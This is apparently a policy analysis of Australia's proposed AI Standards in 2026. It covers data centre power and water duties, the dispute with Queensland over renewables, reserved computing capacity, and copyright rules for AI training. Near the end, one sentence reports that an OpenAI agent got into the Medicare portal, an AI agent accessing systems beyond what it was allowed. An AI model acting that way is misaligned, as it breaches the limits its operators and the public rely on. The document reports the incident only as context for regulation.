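### How much power, and which centres

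The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the National Electricity Market, the grid that covers the eastern and southern states but not Western Australia or the Northern Territory. In August 2026 it forecast that data centres' share of that grid's electricity use would rise from about 3% to about 13% by 2036, Information Age reported. By then, they would use about as much electricity as all the homes in New South Wales and Victoria use now. AEMO had previously expected data centres to reach this level only after 2050, and after such a large revision the forecast could change again. AEMO counted 225 data centre projects at some stage of getting a connection, but said that developers had cancelled about a third of newly proposed projects in the past year.

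AirTrunk's industry report *Data Centres as Enabling Infrastructure* (2025) similarly estimates that data centres currently use 3.9 terawatt hours of electricity a year, or 2% of the national total, and forecasts that their share will reach around 6% by 2030.

The federal consultation paper of September 2026 proposed sorting data centres by size. According to *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026), sites below 30 megawatts (MW) would be exempt, and those between 30 MW and 100 MW would have baseline energy and water duties. Sites above 100 MW, and portfolios totalling 150 MW, would have further duties on community engagement and workforce development. A 30 MW centre running at 80% of capacity uses as much electricity as about 38,000 homes.

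The industry already knew the 30 MW and 100 MW thresholds because the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules for the grid, had used them in a draft technical standard, as PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* describes. Any threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it. Five centres of 29 MW use as much power as one of 145 MW, yet their owner might have no obligations. Counting a company's whole portfolio could prevent this, but only if the count includes small sites and also triggers the energy and water duties.

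### Paying for new generation

A data centre operator can underwrite a wind farm without owning any turbines by signing a contract to buy its output for perhaps ten or fifteen years. Banks are more willing to lend to the developer when the power has a committed buyer.

Buying a wind farm's output adds supply only if the wind farm would not have been built otherwise. An operator that buys the output of a ten-year-old wind farm takes it away from other customers, and a coal or gas plant may make up the difference. New South Wales has proposed that, under its own rules, the energy project must not have reached its final investment decision when the operator signs, according to Mallesons' *Another big day for data centres in NSW* (2026). Officials can check this easily, but a project that was about to be funded anyway would still pass.

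Federal, state and territory energy ministers asked the AEMC in May 2026 how they could make data centres fully offset their demand. It answered in July with four linked policies, set out in AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026):

| Policy | What the data centre would do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable certificates | Hand over certificates from new renewable generators to match its consumption | Clean Energy Regulator |
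| Firm contracts | Prove that contracts, storage or flexible demand cover its load | Australian Energy Regulator |
| Registration | Register with AEMO and possibly send it live data on power use | AEMO and the Australian Energy Regulator |
| Connection agreements | Get a quicker connection in return for flexible demand or for sharing a site with generation or storage | Network companies, in negotiation |

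The certificates already exist under the federal Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin scheme. Each represents one megawatt hour (MWh) of renewable electricity. Because data centres could use only certificates from new generators, the AEMC expects the price to rise until it is high enough to get new projects built. The operator could buy certificates from the cheapest seller, or reduce the number it needs by installing solar panels or storage on site.

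### Why a yearly balance is not enough

For example, a 100 MW centre that runs at 80% of capacity on average draws 80 MW for 8,760 hours, or 700,800 MWh a year. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% produces a quarter of what it would if it always ran at full power, so the operator would need 320 MW of solar to match the centre's consumption, or about 229 MW of wind at a capacity factor of 35%.

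An operator that paid for the solar farm would have satisfied Albanese's test of putting back as much as it takes out, because over a year the farm generates as much electricity as the centre uses. But at noon on a clear day the farm might produce 300 MW, nearly four times what the centre needs, when rooftop panels have already made power cheap. At 8pm the farm produces nothing, and the centre still takes 80 MW from the grid while households are cooking dinner.

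Firming fills these gaps. If the solar farm powers the centre for ten hours a day, another source has to supply 80 MW for the other fourteen, or 1,120 MWh a night. A battery could do this, but batteries lose energy between charging and discharging. At a loss of 15%, the solar farm would have to grow from 320 MW to about 353 MW. A battery sized for one night would not last through a cloudy week, since five days of the centre's full demand come to 9,600 MWh. To cover such a week, the operator would need wind power from another region, pumped hydro (water pumped uphill when power is cheap and released through turbines later) or a gas plant that runs only occasionally. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists batteries, pumped hydro and gas as the kinds of firming in the federal proposal.

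The AEMC's first two policies address this problem. The AEMC would split the certificate duty into periods of the day, such as peak and off-peak. If the peak ran from 5pm to 9pm, the centre in the example would need 116,800 certificates a year from power generated in those four hours, and its solar farm could supply few of them. Peak certificates would cost more, which would reward generators that produce when power is scarce. The AEMC considered this simpler than making operators match their consumption hour by hour, but it is less exact because extra wind power on one evening could make up for a shortfall on another.

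The duty to hold contracts for reliable power would cover more of a data centre's demand on a windless day. The Australian Energy Regulator would judge how reliable each contract is, and a contract with a single solar farm would count for little. Emergency generators that don't take part in the market might not count at all. A contract with an old coal plant would be reliable but add no capacity, so the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) wants part of the cover to come from new generators and storage. An operator without enough cover would face financial penalties and would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, proposed a change to the market rules along these lines in October.

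Timing may cause more trouble than the arithmetic. A developer can sometimes finish a data centre before the wind farm it has contracted with is ready, and operators told the AEMC that speed of approval, construction and connection matters most to their investment. The AEMC therefore raised the option of letting developers temporarily use certificates from existing generators. Until the wind farm was ready, the data centre would draw on supply that other customers need. *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson, 2026) reported that this approach could add $40 billion to power bills, and that data centres should carry the extra cost. *Giant loophole* (Hannam, 2026) reported that renewable developers disagree about how certificates should work, although they all stand to gain from the duty.

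The AEMC's timetable would also leave a gap. It estimated that the certificates could be working about a year after a federal law triggers them. Changes to the market rules would take 12 to 18 months to make and another 12 to 18 to implement, so a change proposed in October 2026 would not bind anyone until about October 2028. The AEMC also recommended against applying the duties retrospectively, which gives developers a reason to finish their approvals early.

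### Connection costs and cutting demand

Albanese promised that households and other businesses would not pay any of the cost of connecting data centres to the grid. The cable from a site to the nearest substation is easy to charge for, because only one customer uses it. Upgrades deeper in the network are harder to charge for. If a new centre uses up a transmission line's spare capacity and the network company has to build another line, households will use it too, and somebody has to decide how to divide the cost.

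Bowen has started a process to change how networks recover these shared costs. MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery* (2026) explains that the aim is for large users to underwrite them so that other customers don't pay. It also reports that New South Wales introduced a bill on 5 August to charge data centres for network infrastructure under its own rules. The state has gone further than the federal government in naming prices. Corrs' *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper* (2026) lists a proposed entry bond of A$30,000 per MW and a major network upgrade fee of A$200,000 per MW. A 100 MW centre would provide a bond of A$3 million and pay A$20 million if the upgrade fee applied.

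The A$20 million fee is small compared with the cost of the building. AirTrunk's planned centre in Western Sydney could exceed 1,000 MW and would cost $5 billion, or around $5 million per MW, so a fee at the proposed rate would add about 4%. The bond addresses the risk that a network company builds a line for a centre that never opens, leaving other customers to pay for it. A third of proposed projects fall through. It is doubtful that a A$3 million bond is enough to discourage speculative applications, given how much a site with a grid connection can be worth.

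It is not settled how far the duty to cut demand would be compulsory. International Business Times describes mandatory reductions when the regional grid is under peak stress. The AEMC preferred incentives, such as a faster connection for a centre that agrees to be flexible, though it saw value in letting AEMO give orders to registered centres in an emergency. It wanted to allow for differences between centres. A company training a model can save its progress, pause for three hours and resume, though some chips would sit idle. A centre that processes card payments can't pause, but it could switch to a battery. It would need 60 MWh of storage to take 20 MW off the grid for three hours. Diesel generators would also work, but their fumes would affect neighbours.

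A planned cut in a data centre's demand helps the grid, but a sudden one can damage it. When a fault makes the voltage dip, many data centres disconnect immediately to protect their equipment, which leaves the grid with too much generation for the remaining demand. The AEMC describes cascading failures abroad after data centres disconnected in this way. Its draft technical standard would require large centres to stay connected through certain disturbances. An operator could therefore reasonably be ordered to reduce demand one day and penalised for disconnecting suddenly the next.

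Clayton Utz expects governments to enforce the energy duties mainly by making compliance a condition of the connection agreement. This gives regulators strong leverage before a centre opens, because the operator can't run it without a connection. Once the centre serves hospitals and banks, few regulators could cut it off, so the law would need fines as well.

### Water

Albanese promised that data centres would have to minimise their water use and maximise their energy efficiency. These aims conflict because evaporating water is an efficient way to remove heat, while sealed cooling systems that consume hardly any water usually need more electricity, especially on hot days. The government hasn't said how operators should weigh water use against power use, and the best balance will differ between Sydney in a drought and Tasmania.

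Recycled water eases the conflict because operators can evaporate it for cooling without using drinking water. It requires treatment plants and separate pipes, and the promise that operators pay for additional water infrastructure applies to these. New South Wales has asked its pricing tribunal to review what data centres pay for water, according to Clayton Utz.

The available estimates of water demand come from industry. AirTrunk says data centres use 5.5 billion litres of potable water a year, or 0.04% of the national total. That percentage looks too low, because it implies a total of 13,750 billion litres, which is closer to all the water Australia consumes, including irrigation, than to its drinking water. The city figures are more useful. Data centres use 0.7% of Sydney's water and 0.2% of Melbourne's, and AirTrunk forecasts that these shares will be 1.9% and 0.9% in 2030.

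AirTrunk's water and electricity figures work out to about 1.4 litres per kilowatt hour. At that rate, the 100 MW centre in the example would use nearly a billion litres a year, about as much as 5,000 households using 200,000 litres each. Average use understates the strain on water supplies because cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when gardens also need the most. A limit on annual consumption alone would not address these peaks, just as an annual energy balance does not show whether there is enough power in the evening.

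### Where data centres can go

The promise about location is the least developed. Albanese wanted to keep data centres from competing with housing, but he announced no test for deciding when a data centre does so. Pinsent Masons reports that the Housing Industry Association, which represents home builders, warned that some states had fast-tracked data centres on land once earmarked for homes.

National Cabinet included land use in the August agreement. A month later, PM&C's consultation paper listed five requirements for large data centres, covering energy, water, costs to consumers, community engagement and skills. None of the headings mentions location. The government may intend to handle siting through the requirement to engage with communities and councils, but a requirement to engage doesn't specify which land developers should avoid.

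A federal ban on particular sites would be awkward, because the states zone land and the federal government has promised not to duplicate their planning systems. The AEMC suggested that each state draw up a data centre infrastructure plan with its network companies, showing where the grid and water supply have spare capacity. A developer who chose one of those places might get a faster connection. This would probably steer many projects without a ban. It wouldn't always protect housing, though, since home builders also want land with good power and water.

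### The dispute over renewables

In July Albanese said that data centres would have to "build new renewable generation – and firming". Energy ministers agreed that month to move ahead with rules requiring additional renewable and firming generation, though Queensland and the Northern Territory dissented, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). Bowen said the Commonwealth could override states that refused.

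Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, told his parliament on 25 August that the state would not support rules requiring data centres to source power exclusively from renewables. "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra", he said. He argued that Queensland owns generation, transmission and distribution, and has plenty of coal, gas and renewable energy to offer. The Northern Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, objected to Canberra overriding the territory's decisions on energy and investment. Angus Taylor, the federal opposition leader, said a plan that wasn't technology neutral would raise energy costs for everyone.

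Crisafulli was criticising a stricter rule than the one Albanese had announced. A data centre that pays for a new solar farm still runs on grid power, which in Queensland at night comes mostly from coal. The two disagreed over whether a new centre must add renewable supply or can use existing coal and gas plants.

The federal side had two main reasons for requiring new supply. One was to stop states competing for investment by offering easier energy rules. The Productivity Commission's *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* similarly supports a national approach because one state's rules can harm the national interest. The other was that Australia is about to lose much of its coal power. Gregor Verbic, an energy expert at the University of Sydney, said several coal-fired stations were about to close and new capacity was not arriving fast enough. He thought gas could help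 with firming but was too expensive to run continuously, and that renewables with large-scale storage would be cheaper.

Queensland's connection to the other eastern states weakens its argument. Its apparent surplus of power can flow south to New South Wales, so a large new centre near Brisbane could raise prices in Sydney as well. The Northern Territory has a better case because its grids don't connect to the national market and its choices have little effect on anyone else's bills, although the Territory's emissions still count towards the national total.

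The communiqué from the 26 August meeting of National Cabinet (2026) commits the Commonwealth to work with the states and territories on "consistent mandatory standards for data centre energy, water and land-use". It does not contain the word "renewable" or give any state permission to use coal or gas.

Press accounts differ on how much Albanese conceded. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) reported that two jurisdictions had forced him to back down. Greene, in *National Cabinet Meeting*, wrote that he appeared to have made concessions, and W.Media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) called the result a compromise. Albanese said the leaders had reached a common position that accommodated differences between states "in a flexible way". South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, said they had agreed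 that data centres would be powered mainly by renewables, while acknowledging Queensland's state-owned generation.

Albanese retreated from the uniform renewables rule he had promised in July when he could not get all the leaders to sign it. It is less certain that he abandoned the rule elsewhere. International Business Times reported in October that the federal proposal still required operators to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset their demand. But Hannam (2026) reported in *Massive loophole* that the consultation paper had raised doubts about the government's determination to power new centres with renewables. The bill will have to specify whether Queensland and the Northern Territory get an exemption, a lower percentage or more time.

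The AEMC's design could accommodate any of these. The AEMC suggested that individual jurisdictions might set the share of demand that data centres must offset, and that some might opt out of the contract duty. However, a developer could then choose Queensland to avoid paying for a wind farm, and the federal government wanted to prevent this kind of competition between states.

Albanese probably conceded for political reasons more than legal ones. The government needs the states to approve sites and connections, and a long dispute with Queensland would have delayed the certainty it had promised investors. Albanese told reporters that the Commonwealth could legislate under the corporations power, which lets the federal Parliament make laws about companies. Clayton Utz was unsure that the Commonwealth could override the states on this point. The High Court read the power broadly in 2006, when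 it upheld federal workplace laws, so a duty on the company that owns a data centre looks fairly safe. An order to a state about how to run its own power stations would be riskier. The Northern Territory has less protection than the states, because the Constitution lets the federal Parliament legislate for territories directly.

### Reserving computing capacity for Australians

In November, Parliament's Joint Select Committee backed national standards on energy, water and location. It also supported more investment in data centres, conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, and computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

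One argument for a reserve is that little of the money spent on a data centre stays in Australia. Tim Toohey of the investment firm Yarra Capital Management estimates that imports, mostly servers and chips, could make up more than 80% of the cost of a typical AI data centre, W.Media reported. A centre also employs few people once it is built. Access to its computers would give Australian researchers and start-ups a more lasting benefit, and the March 2026 expectations already asked for such access on favourable terms.

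Western Australia has a comparable policy for gas, which requires exporters to set aside the equivalent of 15% of their production for local customers. Computing is harder to reserve because nobody can store it. If universities don't use their share of the chips on a Sunday night, that computing time is lost. A right to go to the front of the queue would waste less computing time than a fixed share, but it could interrupt a training run that needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

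The price of reserved capacity matters as much as the quantity. If the law reserved 5% of the 100 MW centre, that would be enough for 2,500 AI chips at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, but a start-up that couldn't afford the commercial rate would gain nothing. A discount would help, but the operator would have to recover the cost from other customers or accept a lower return, on top of paying for its wind farm, its battery and its share of the grid.

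## Copyright and the training of AI on Australian work

Even a company that met every rule on power, water and location could have no lawful way to train a general-purpose model in Australia, because it would need permission to copy most of the training material. Anthropic has agreed to lease part of a proposed data centre hub in Queensland's Western Downs. Unless copyright law changes, Anthropic is expected to run its Claude models there and train them elsewhere, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

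### Why the place of training matters

A novelist in Hobart has the exclusive right to copy and publish her book, and she doesn't have to register it to get that right, as York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context* (2026) explains. A developer training a language model on the book has to copy it into a dataset, and usually makes more copies while cleaning the text and feeding it to the model. If the developer does this in Sydney without her permission, it probably infringes her copyright.

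Australian copyright law has exceptions for specific purposes, such as research or study, news reporting and parody. None clearly covers a company that copies millions of books to build a commercial product. American law has a broader exception, "fair use", which AI companies rely on to defend their training. Australia has no equivalent, as Switzer's *Big AI player agrees to pay $2.2 billion in a copyright settlement* notes.

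If a developer copies an Australian novelist's book in Oregon, the novelist has to rely on American law, because a company infringes Australian copyright only by copying, or authorising copying, in Australia. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted fair use defences in cases about training AI on books. Anthropic, the defendant in one of those cases, still agreed to pay US$1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies. But the settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them in the United States in time, which many Australian authors had no reason to do.

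Selling the finished model in Australia does not clearly bring the training under Australian law. The law restricts imports of infringing copies, but a model might not contain a copy of the book. In November 2025 the English High Court rejected a similar claim by Getty Images against Stability AI because Stability's image model did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and did contain copies. An Australian court could follow either decision. The novelist would have a better case if a chatbot reproduced pages of her book for a reader in Perth, but that case would be about the chatbot's output rather than its training.

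Whether Australian law protects a book therefore depends on where someone copies it, regardless of who wrote it. Under copyright treaties, an American novel has much the same protection in Sydney as the Hobart novel, so a developer training a model in Sydney would need permission for foreign books as well as Australian ones. A developer training in Oregon needs no permission under Australian law, even for Australian books.

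### The exception the government ruled out

Text and data mining means using computers to find patterns in large collections of material, and training a model is one form of it. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission's interim report put forward a copyright exception for text and data mining, as a new kind of "fair dealing", according to the law firm Thomson Geer (2025). Under a broad exception, a developer could copy the Hobart novel in Sydney without asking or paying. A fair dealing exception would be narrower, because a court could still consider whether the copying was fair, including how it affected the market for the book. Neither exception would change the law on training in Oregon.

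The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out an exception on 26 October 2025, saying in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that the government had "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI". She also opened a consultation on whether to create a paid collective licensing scheme under the Copyright Act or keep relying on voluntary licences. The consultation also covered the copyright status of AI-generated material and a possible small claims forum. The Attorney-General's Department describes the forum as a way to deal with infringing AI outputs, so it might not reduce the novelist's costs in a case about training.

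Rowland had described the rejected exception as one that would let developers use creators' work "for free and without permission". That description did not rule out a scheme in which developers pay for the work without needing permission. The law firm Mallesons also thought the consultation might still support "a more qualified fair dealing exception".

### Artists' control and training in Australia

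Albanese went further in July 2026, promising that artists would control the use and price of their work. "Anything less, is theft", he said, and the law would spell this out "plain as day". Bell (2026), of the Melbourne law firm Kalus Kenny Intelex, expected the reforms to expressly prohibit any training on Australian works without authorisation. Such a ban would mostly restate the existing law for training inside Australia.

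The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet puts "strong copyright protections for Australian creators" alongside the Office of AI's job of unlocking AI training in Australia. Both are possible if developers buy enough licences to train with the consent of everyone whose work they use. News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that covers its Australian newspapers. The same year, News Corp's book publisher, HarperCollins, offered some authors US$2,500 a title to let a technology company train on their books for three years, and the authors could refuse.

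The two aims conflict when a developer wants to train on a large part of the public web. The copyright in that material belongs to thousands of publishers and to millions of people who have written blogs or posted photographs, many of whom are impossible to find. If every owner has to agree, the developer can never be sure it has obtained all the permissions it needs, and if each owner can set a price, it can't know the total cost in advance. A government can only remove this problem by taking away some owners' right to refuse.

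Albanese promised this control to journalists, but employers usually own most of the copyright in their staff journalists' articles, so it is unclear whose control he meant. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp in Australia, praised the October 2025 decision for upholding "the creator's right to control access, terms of use and payment", Mediaweek reported. In practice, a publisher would exercise much of that right, and its reporters might have no say in the deal.

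### What the AI companies want

Anthropic tied a proposed US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion) investment in AI infrastructure to certainty about copyright, according to a Treasury briefing note released under freedom of information laws and described in Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty*. Officials wrote the note for Treasurer Jim Chalmers before a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to AI training, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*.

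These officials' summaries don't establish which reform Anthropic wanted. "Certainty" could mean an exception, a scheme that fixes the price in advance, or a clear rule that every use needs a licence, though the last would not make it practical to train on the open web in Australia. Kuang reported in *Australia is changing course on AI* that, after Albanese's speech, Anthropic said it respected the announcement and would take its responsibility to meet the new requirements "seriously".

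The investment was only a proposal. Capital Brief reported that Anthropic wanted 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, almost as much as the whole Australian industry had, and that the head of the lobby group Data Centres Australia had warned the investment might not go ahead.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training its models in Australia until negotiations get past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". The software industry group BSA had asked for a text and data mining exception the previous December. BSA's *Australia* (2025) opposed mandatory licensing as impractical and supported voluntary licences alongside other lawful ways to collect data.

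In late June, Senator David Pocock alleged that the industry had offered at least $50 billion of data centres and a creators' fund of about $350 million a year in exchange for a copyright exemption, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag*. Pocock, who cited a whistleblower, called it the "ultimate dirty deal", and the government rejected the account. Split equally among 100,000 creators, such a fund would pay each of them $3,500 a year.

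Dean Ormston, chief executive of the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied to O'Leary that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment". He told AI companies, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price". This offer is realistic for music because APRA AMCOS can license a large catalogue at once, but nobody could make the same offer for the open web.

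Creators' bodies have good reason to say that a copyright exception for AI training would weaken their bargaining power. But refusing an exception does not by itself earn an Australian novelist anything, because a developer can still train on her book in the United States. She gains only if some developers are willing to pay to train in Australia, or if American law eventually makes them pay there.

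### The leaked proposals

On 15 September 2026 Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential government consultation document titled "AI on Australian Terms". According to Information Age, the document contains two proposals. The first would let an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies train on any other Australian material unless its owner had protected it. Under the second, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights holders' organisations, and each deal would also cover people in the same industry who had never joined the organisation. Under both, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

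The document listed compensation and control among its principles, but the control was weaker than Albanese had promised two months earlier. The novelist could object to the use of her book, but AI companies would no longer have to ask her first. It is not clear how she would object. A website owner can post instructions telling AI companies' software to stay away, but the novelist can't do that on a pirate site that has copied her book, and objecting after training does not remove the book from the model.

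Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description fits the first proposal as it applies to creators who get no deal. The second differs because developers would pay a society that represents the whole industry. The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

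Publishers and other copyright owners from several countries objected in two letters to Albanese. They said in the first, dated 19 October and published by the News Media Alliance (2026), that the proposals would destroy the developing voluntary licensing market. An AI company has little reason to negotiate with the remaining publishers once it has signed the required number of deals. The signatories also said opt-outs had not worked in Europe.

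The second letter, from the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), argued that the proposals would breach several treaties, including Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. Its best point is against a fund that pays only Australians, because developers would also be copying foreign books and the agreement generally requires Australia to treat American copyright owners no worse than its own. The broader claim that compulsory licensing breaches the treaties is harder to assess. Australia already has a compulsory licence for schools, but one for commercial AI training would cover far more material and could compete with the owners' own sales.

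The proposed reforms may also face a constitutional problem. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that a former head of the competition regulator warned of a challenge and preferred negotiated licences or a role for the courts. A challenge would probably rely on the rule that a federal law may acquire property only on "just terms". Copyright owners could argue that a law breaks this rule if it takes away their right to refuse in return for a price they did not agree to.

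### Comparing the options

The options differ in who sets the price and whether they apply to a model that a company trains overseas and sells to Australians.

| Option | Who sets the price | Models trained overseas |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | Owner and developer, or a court if the owner sues | No |
| Voluntary licences | Owner, or a society the owner has joined, with the developer | Only if the developer agrees |
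| Free use after enough deals | Owners who get deals; nobody for the rest | No |
| Extended collective licence | Collecting society and developer | No |
| Statutory licence | Society and developer, or a tribunal if they disagree | No |
| Disclosure of training data | Nobody | Yes, if it covers all models sold in Australia |
| Conditions on selling models | Negotiators, an arbitrator or the government | Yes |

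The Productivity Commission ended up close to the first option. In December 2025 it dropped its proposal for an exception and advised the government to wait three years before creating any for AI. The Digital Creators Coalition quoted this advice to support its own position. The wait would last until about December 2028, nearly two years after the government plans to introduce its bill. By then there should be more court rulings overseas and more evidence on whether developers are buying licences. Waiting would mainly hurt creators whose work companies are already using overseas. The Commission did not rule out an exception after three years, which the Coalition would presumably oppose then too.

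Voluntary licences keep Albanese's promise best. The Copyright Agency (2025), which collects fees for writers, artists and publishers, told the government it knew of no market failure in licensing text and images. It has also extended its licence for businesses so that staff can put news articles into AI prompts (Copyright Agency, 2026). This brings in useful income, but prompting is a different use from training. Big publishers can negotiate directly with an AI company, but a Hobart novelist will probably get a deal only if her publisher or a society arranges one. A contract can cover training anywhere, as OpenAI's deal with News Corp shows, but an overseas developer that thinks American law lets it train for free has less reason to sign.

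The second leaked proposal, an extended collective licence, is meant to help smaller copyright owners. Under it, a collecting society negotiates for everyone in its field and pays members and non-members alike unless they have opted out. Screenrights (2025), which collects royalties for screen works, supports such a scheme because it would "level up access to licensing", particularly for smaller copyright holders. Creators' bodies therefore do not all agree. A documentary maker whom no AI company would approach may prefer a modest payment to a right of refusal, while a bestselling author has more to lose. The society would have to find the non-members it collects for, or their money would go to someone else.

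A statutory licence goes further, because an owner normally can't opt out of it. Australian schools already copy books and articles under such a licence. They don't need permission, but they pay a collecting society, and the Copyright Tribunal can decide the amount if the two sides can't agree. A similar licence for AI training would give AI companies the most certainty, but it also fails Albanese's test most clearly, because the artist wouldn't control the use or the price.

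None of these schemes helps creators much if they can't find out whether a company used their work. In Pursuit's *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, payment depends on technology that makes training data transparent. The EU already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary that names large datasets would not tell a novelist whether her book was in them. A searchable list of titles would be more useful because it would show her whom to ask for payment, although it would not set a price.

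The most direct answer to overseas training would be for Parliament to require any company that sells a large model in Australia to show that it has paid for the Australian work in it, wherever it trained the model. The EU goes partway by expecting developers that sell there to have a copyright policy even if they train elsewhere. Australia's 2021 law on payments for news also used access to customers as leverage. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers under the threat that an arbitrator would set the price, though Facebook's owner, Meta, later declined to renew its deals. AI companies could likewise refuse to make or renew deals, and the United States could retaliate through trade measures. The Copyright Agency said it would raise compensation for overseas training with the government separately.

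### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Parliament's Joint Select Committee asked for a review of copyright settings in its October letter to Albanese, noting that companies overseas were training models on Australian content without paying its creators, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's co-chair Jonno Duniam, an opposition senator, said copyright holders needed control and compensation.

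The committee's final report of 24 November makes a narrower recommendation. It asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies training large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also recommends transparency about training data. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the committee did not explain how the payments would work.

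As worded, the payment recommendation would not cover the overseas training that the committee had complained about six weeks earlier. It could give developers another reason to train overseas, because only companies that train in Australia would risk the penalties. The transparency recommendation could help if it applied to every model sold in Australia.

In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Bansal argues that payment and control are separate. Under a payment scheme, training can go ahead once the developer pays, whereas plaintiffs in a lawsuit can argue that it should not have happened without consent. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. A case over training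 would probably have to address where the companies made their copies.

### Which bill

The government has not said whether the copyright change will be in the Standards bill or in a separate one. The Prime Minister's department describes copyright protection as part of the Standards, and Bansal expects draft copyright legislation in early 2027, when the Standards bill is also due. But after the July speech, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported that the government was still consulting on whether creators' rights needed further legislation. Compulsory or extended licensing would almost certainly require amending the Copyright Act, which Parliament could do through either bill.

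The Coalition and the Greens both attacked the leaked proposals, and the government usually needs one of them to pass a bill in the Senate. If the government put an opt-out scheme in the Standards bill, the dispute over it could also delay the data centre and frontier safety duties.

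## What changes, and for whom, compared with the voluntary guidance

The government's voluntary guidance is for every organisation that develops or uses AI, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The Standards would create enforceable duties only for companies that run large data centres, develop the most capable models or train models on Australian work. If Parliament passes only what ministers have announced so far, most businesses that use AI will have the same legal duties as before.

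The mandatory guardrails proposal that the government dropped would have bound more companies than the Standards, including many that only use AI.

| | Voluntary AI Safety Standard (2024) | Mandatory guardrails proposal (2024, dropped) | Australian Standards for AI (as announced by December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who it addresses** | All organisations in the AI supply chain | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and general-purpose models | Operators of large data centres; frontier AI developers; companies that train on Australian work |
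| **What triggers a duty** | Nothing; organisations choose to take part | A high-risk use, or a general-purpose model | The size of a site; the capability of a model; the use of Australian work in training |
| **What they must do** | Ten guardrails, all optional | Nine similar guardrails and a conformity assessment | Pay for new power and grid connection and save water; meet six safety duties; respect artists' control |
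| **Who checks** | The organisation, or third parties it invites | The developer, an outside assessor or a government body | Probably energy regulators for power; the AI Safety Institute and a new regulator for models; undecided for copyright |
| **What follows a breach** | Nothing | Penalties, which the paper did not set | "Significant" penalties for frontier developers; undecided for the others |

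The biggest difference is what triggers a duty. In 2024, officials mostly started from the people an AI system could harm, so the duties depended on what an organisation used the system for. The duties ministers have now announced depend on the size of a building, the capability of a model or the material used to train it. A bank could double the number of people its lending software assesses without triggering any of these duties.

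### A frontier AI developer

The 2024 standard contained little for developers such as OpenAI, because most of its practical advice was for deployers. The National AI Centre added practices for developers in October 2025, such as telling the businesses that build on a model about its risks and giving them a way to report unexpected behaviour. It also warned that a chatbot able to write code could "autonomously hack into critical systems". Eight months later, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal. Because the guidance was voluntary, it made no legal difference whether the company had followed it.

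Under existing general laws, a frontier developer needs permission to copy protected work in Australia, must not mislead its customers, and may have to pay compensation if a defective product injures someone. But none of these laws requires it to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.

The guardrails would have required such tests, and they were stricter than the Standards about release, because a developer would have had to complete a conformity assessment before putting a general-purpose model on the market. Under the November plan, a developer would have to let evaluators examine its models, but ministers have not announced a test that a model must pass before release. The Standards are stricter about incidents, since none of the ten guardrails required anyone to notify the government when something goes wrong.

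Officials said the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, questioned whether the plan included enough people able to do the work.

Reports differ slightly on which developers the law would cover. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) refers to all frontier companies "operating in Australia", while EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) describes companies that want to operate there. If compliance is a condition of entry, the regulator might be able to keep a company out of the market as well as fine it. Clayton Utz had taken the July speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would be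 conditional. But ministers have not announced a licence, and a fine is the only penalty they have clearly promised.

### The operator of a 100 MW data centre

The operator of a 100 MW data centre might not develop or use any AI itself, and might instead rent its halls to a cloud company that runs other businesses' models. The 2024 standard and the guardrails proposal did not regulate the power, water or location of data centres, so an operator that was only a landlord would have had no duties under either.

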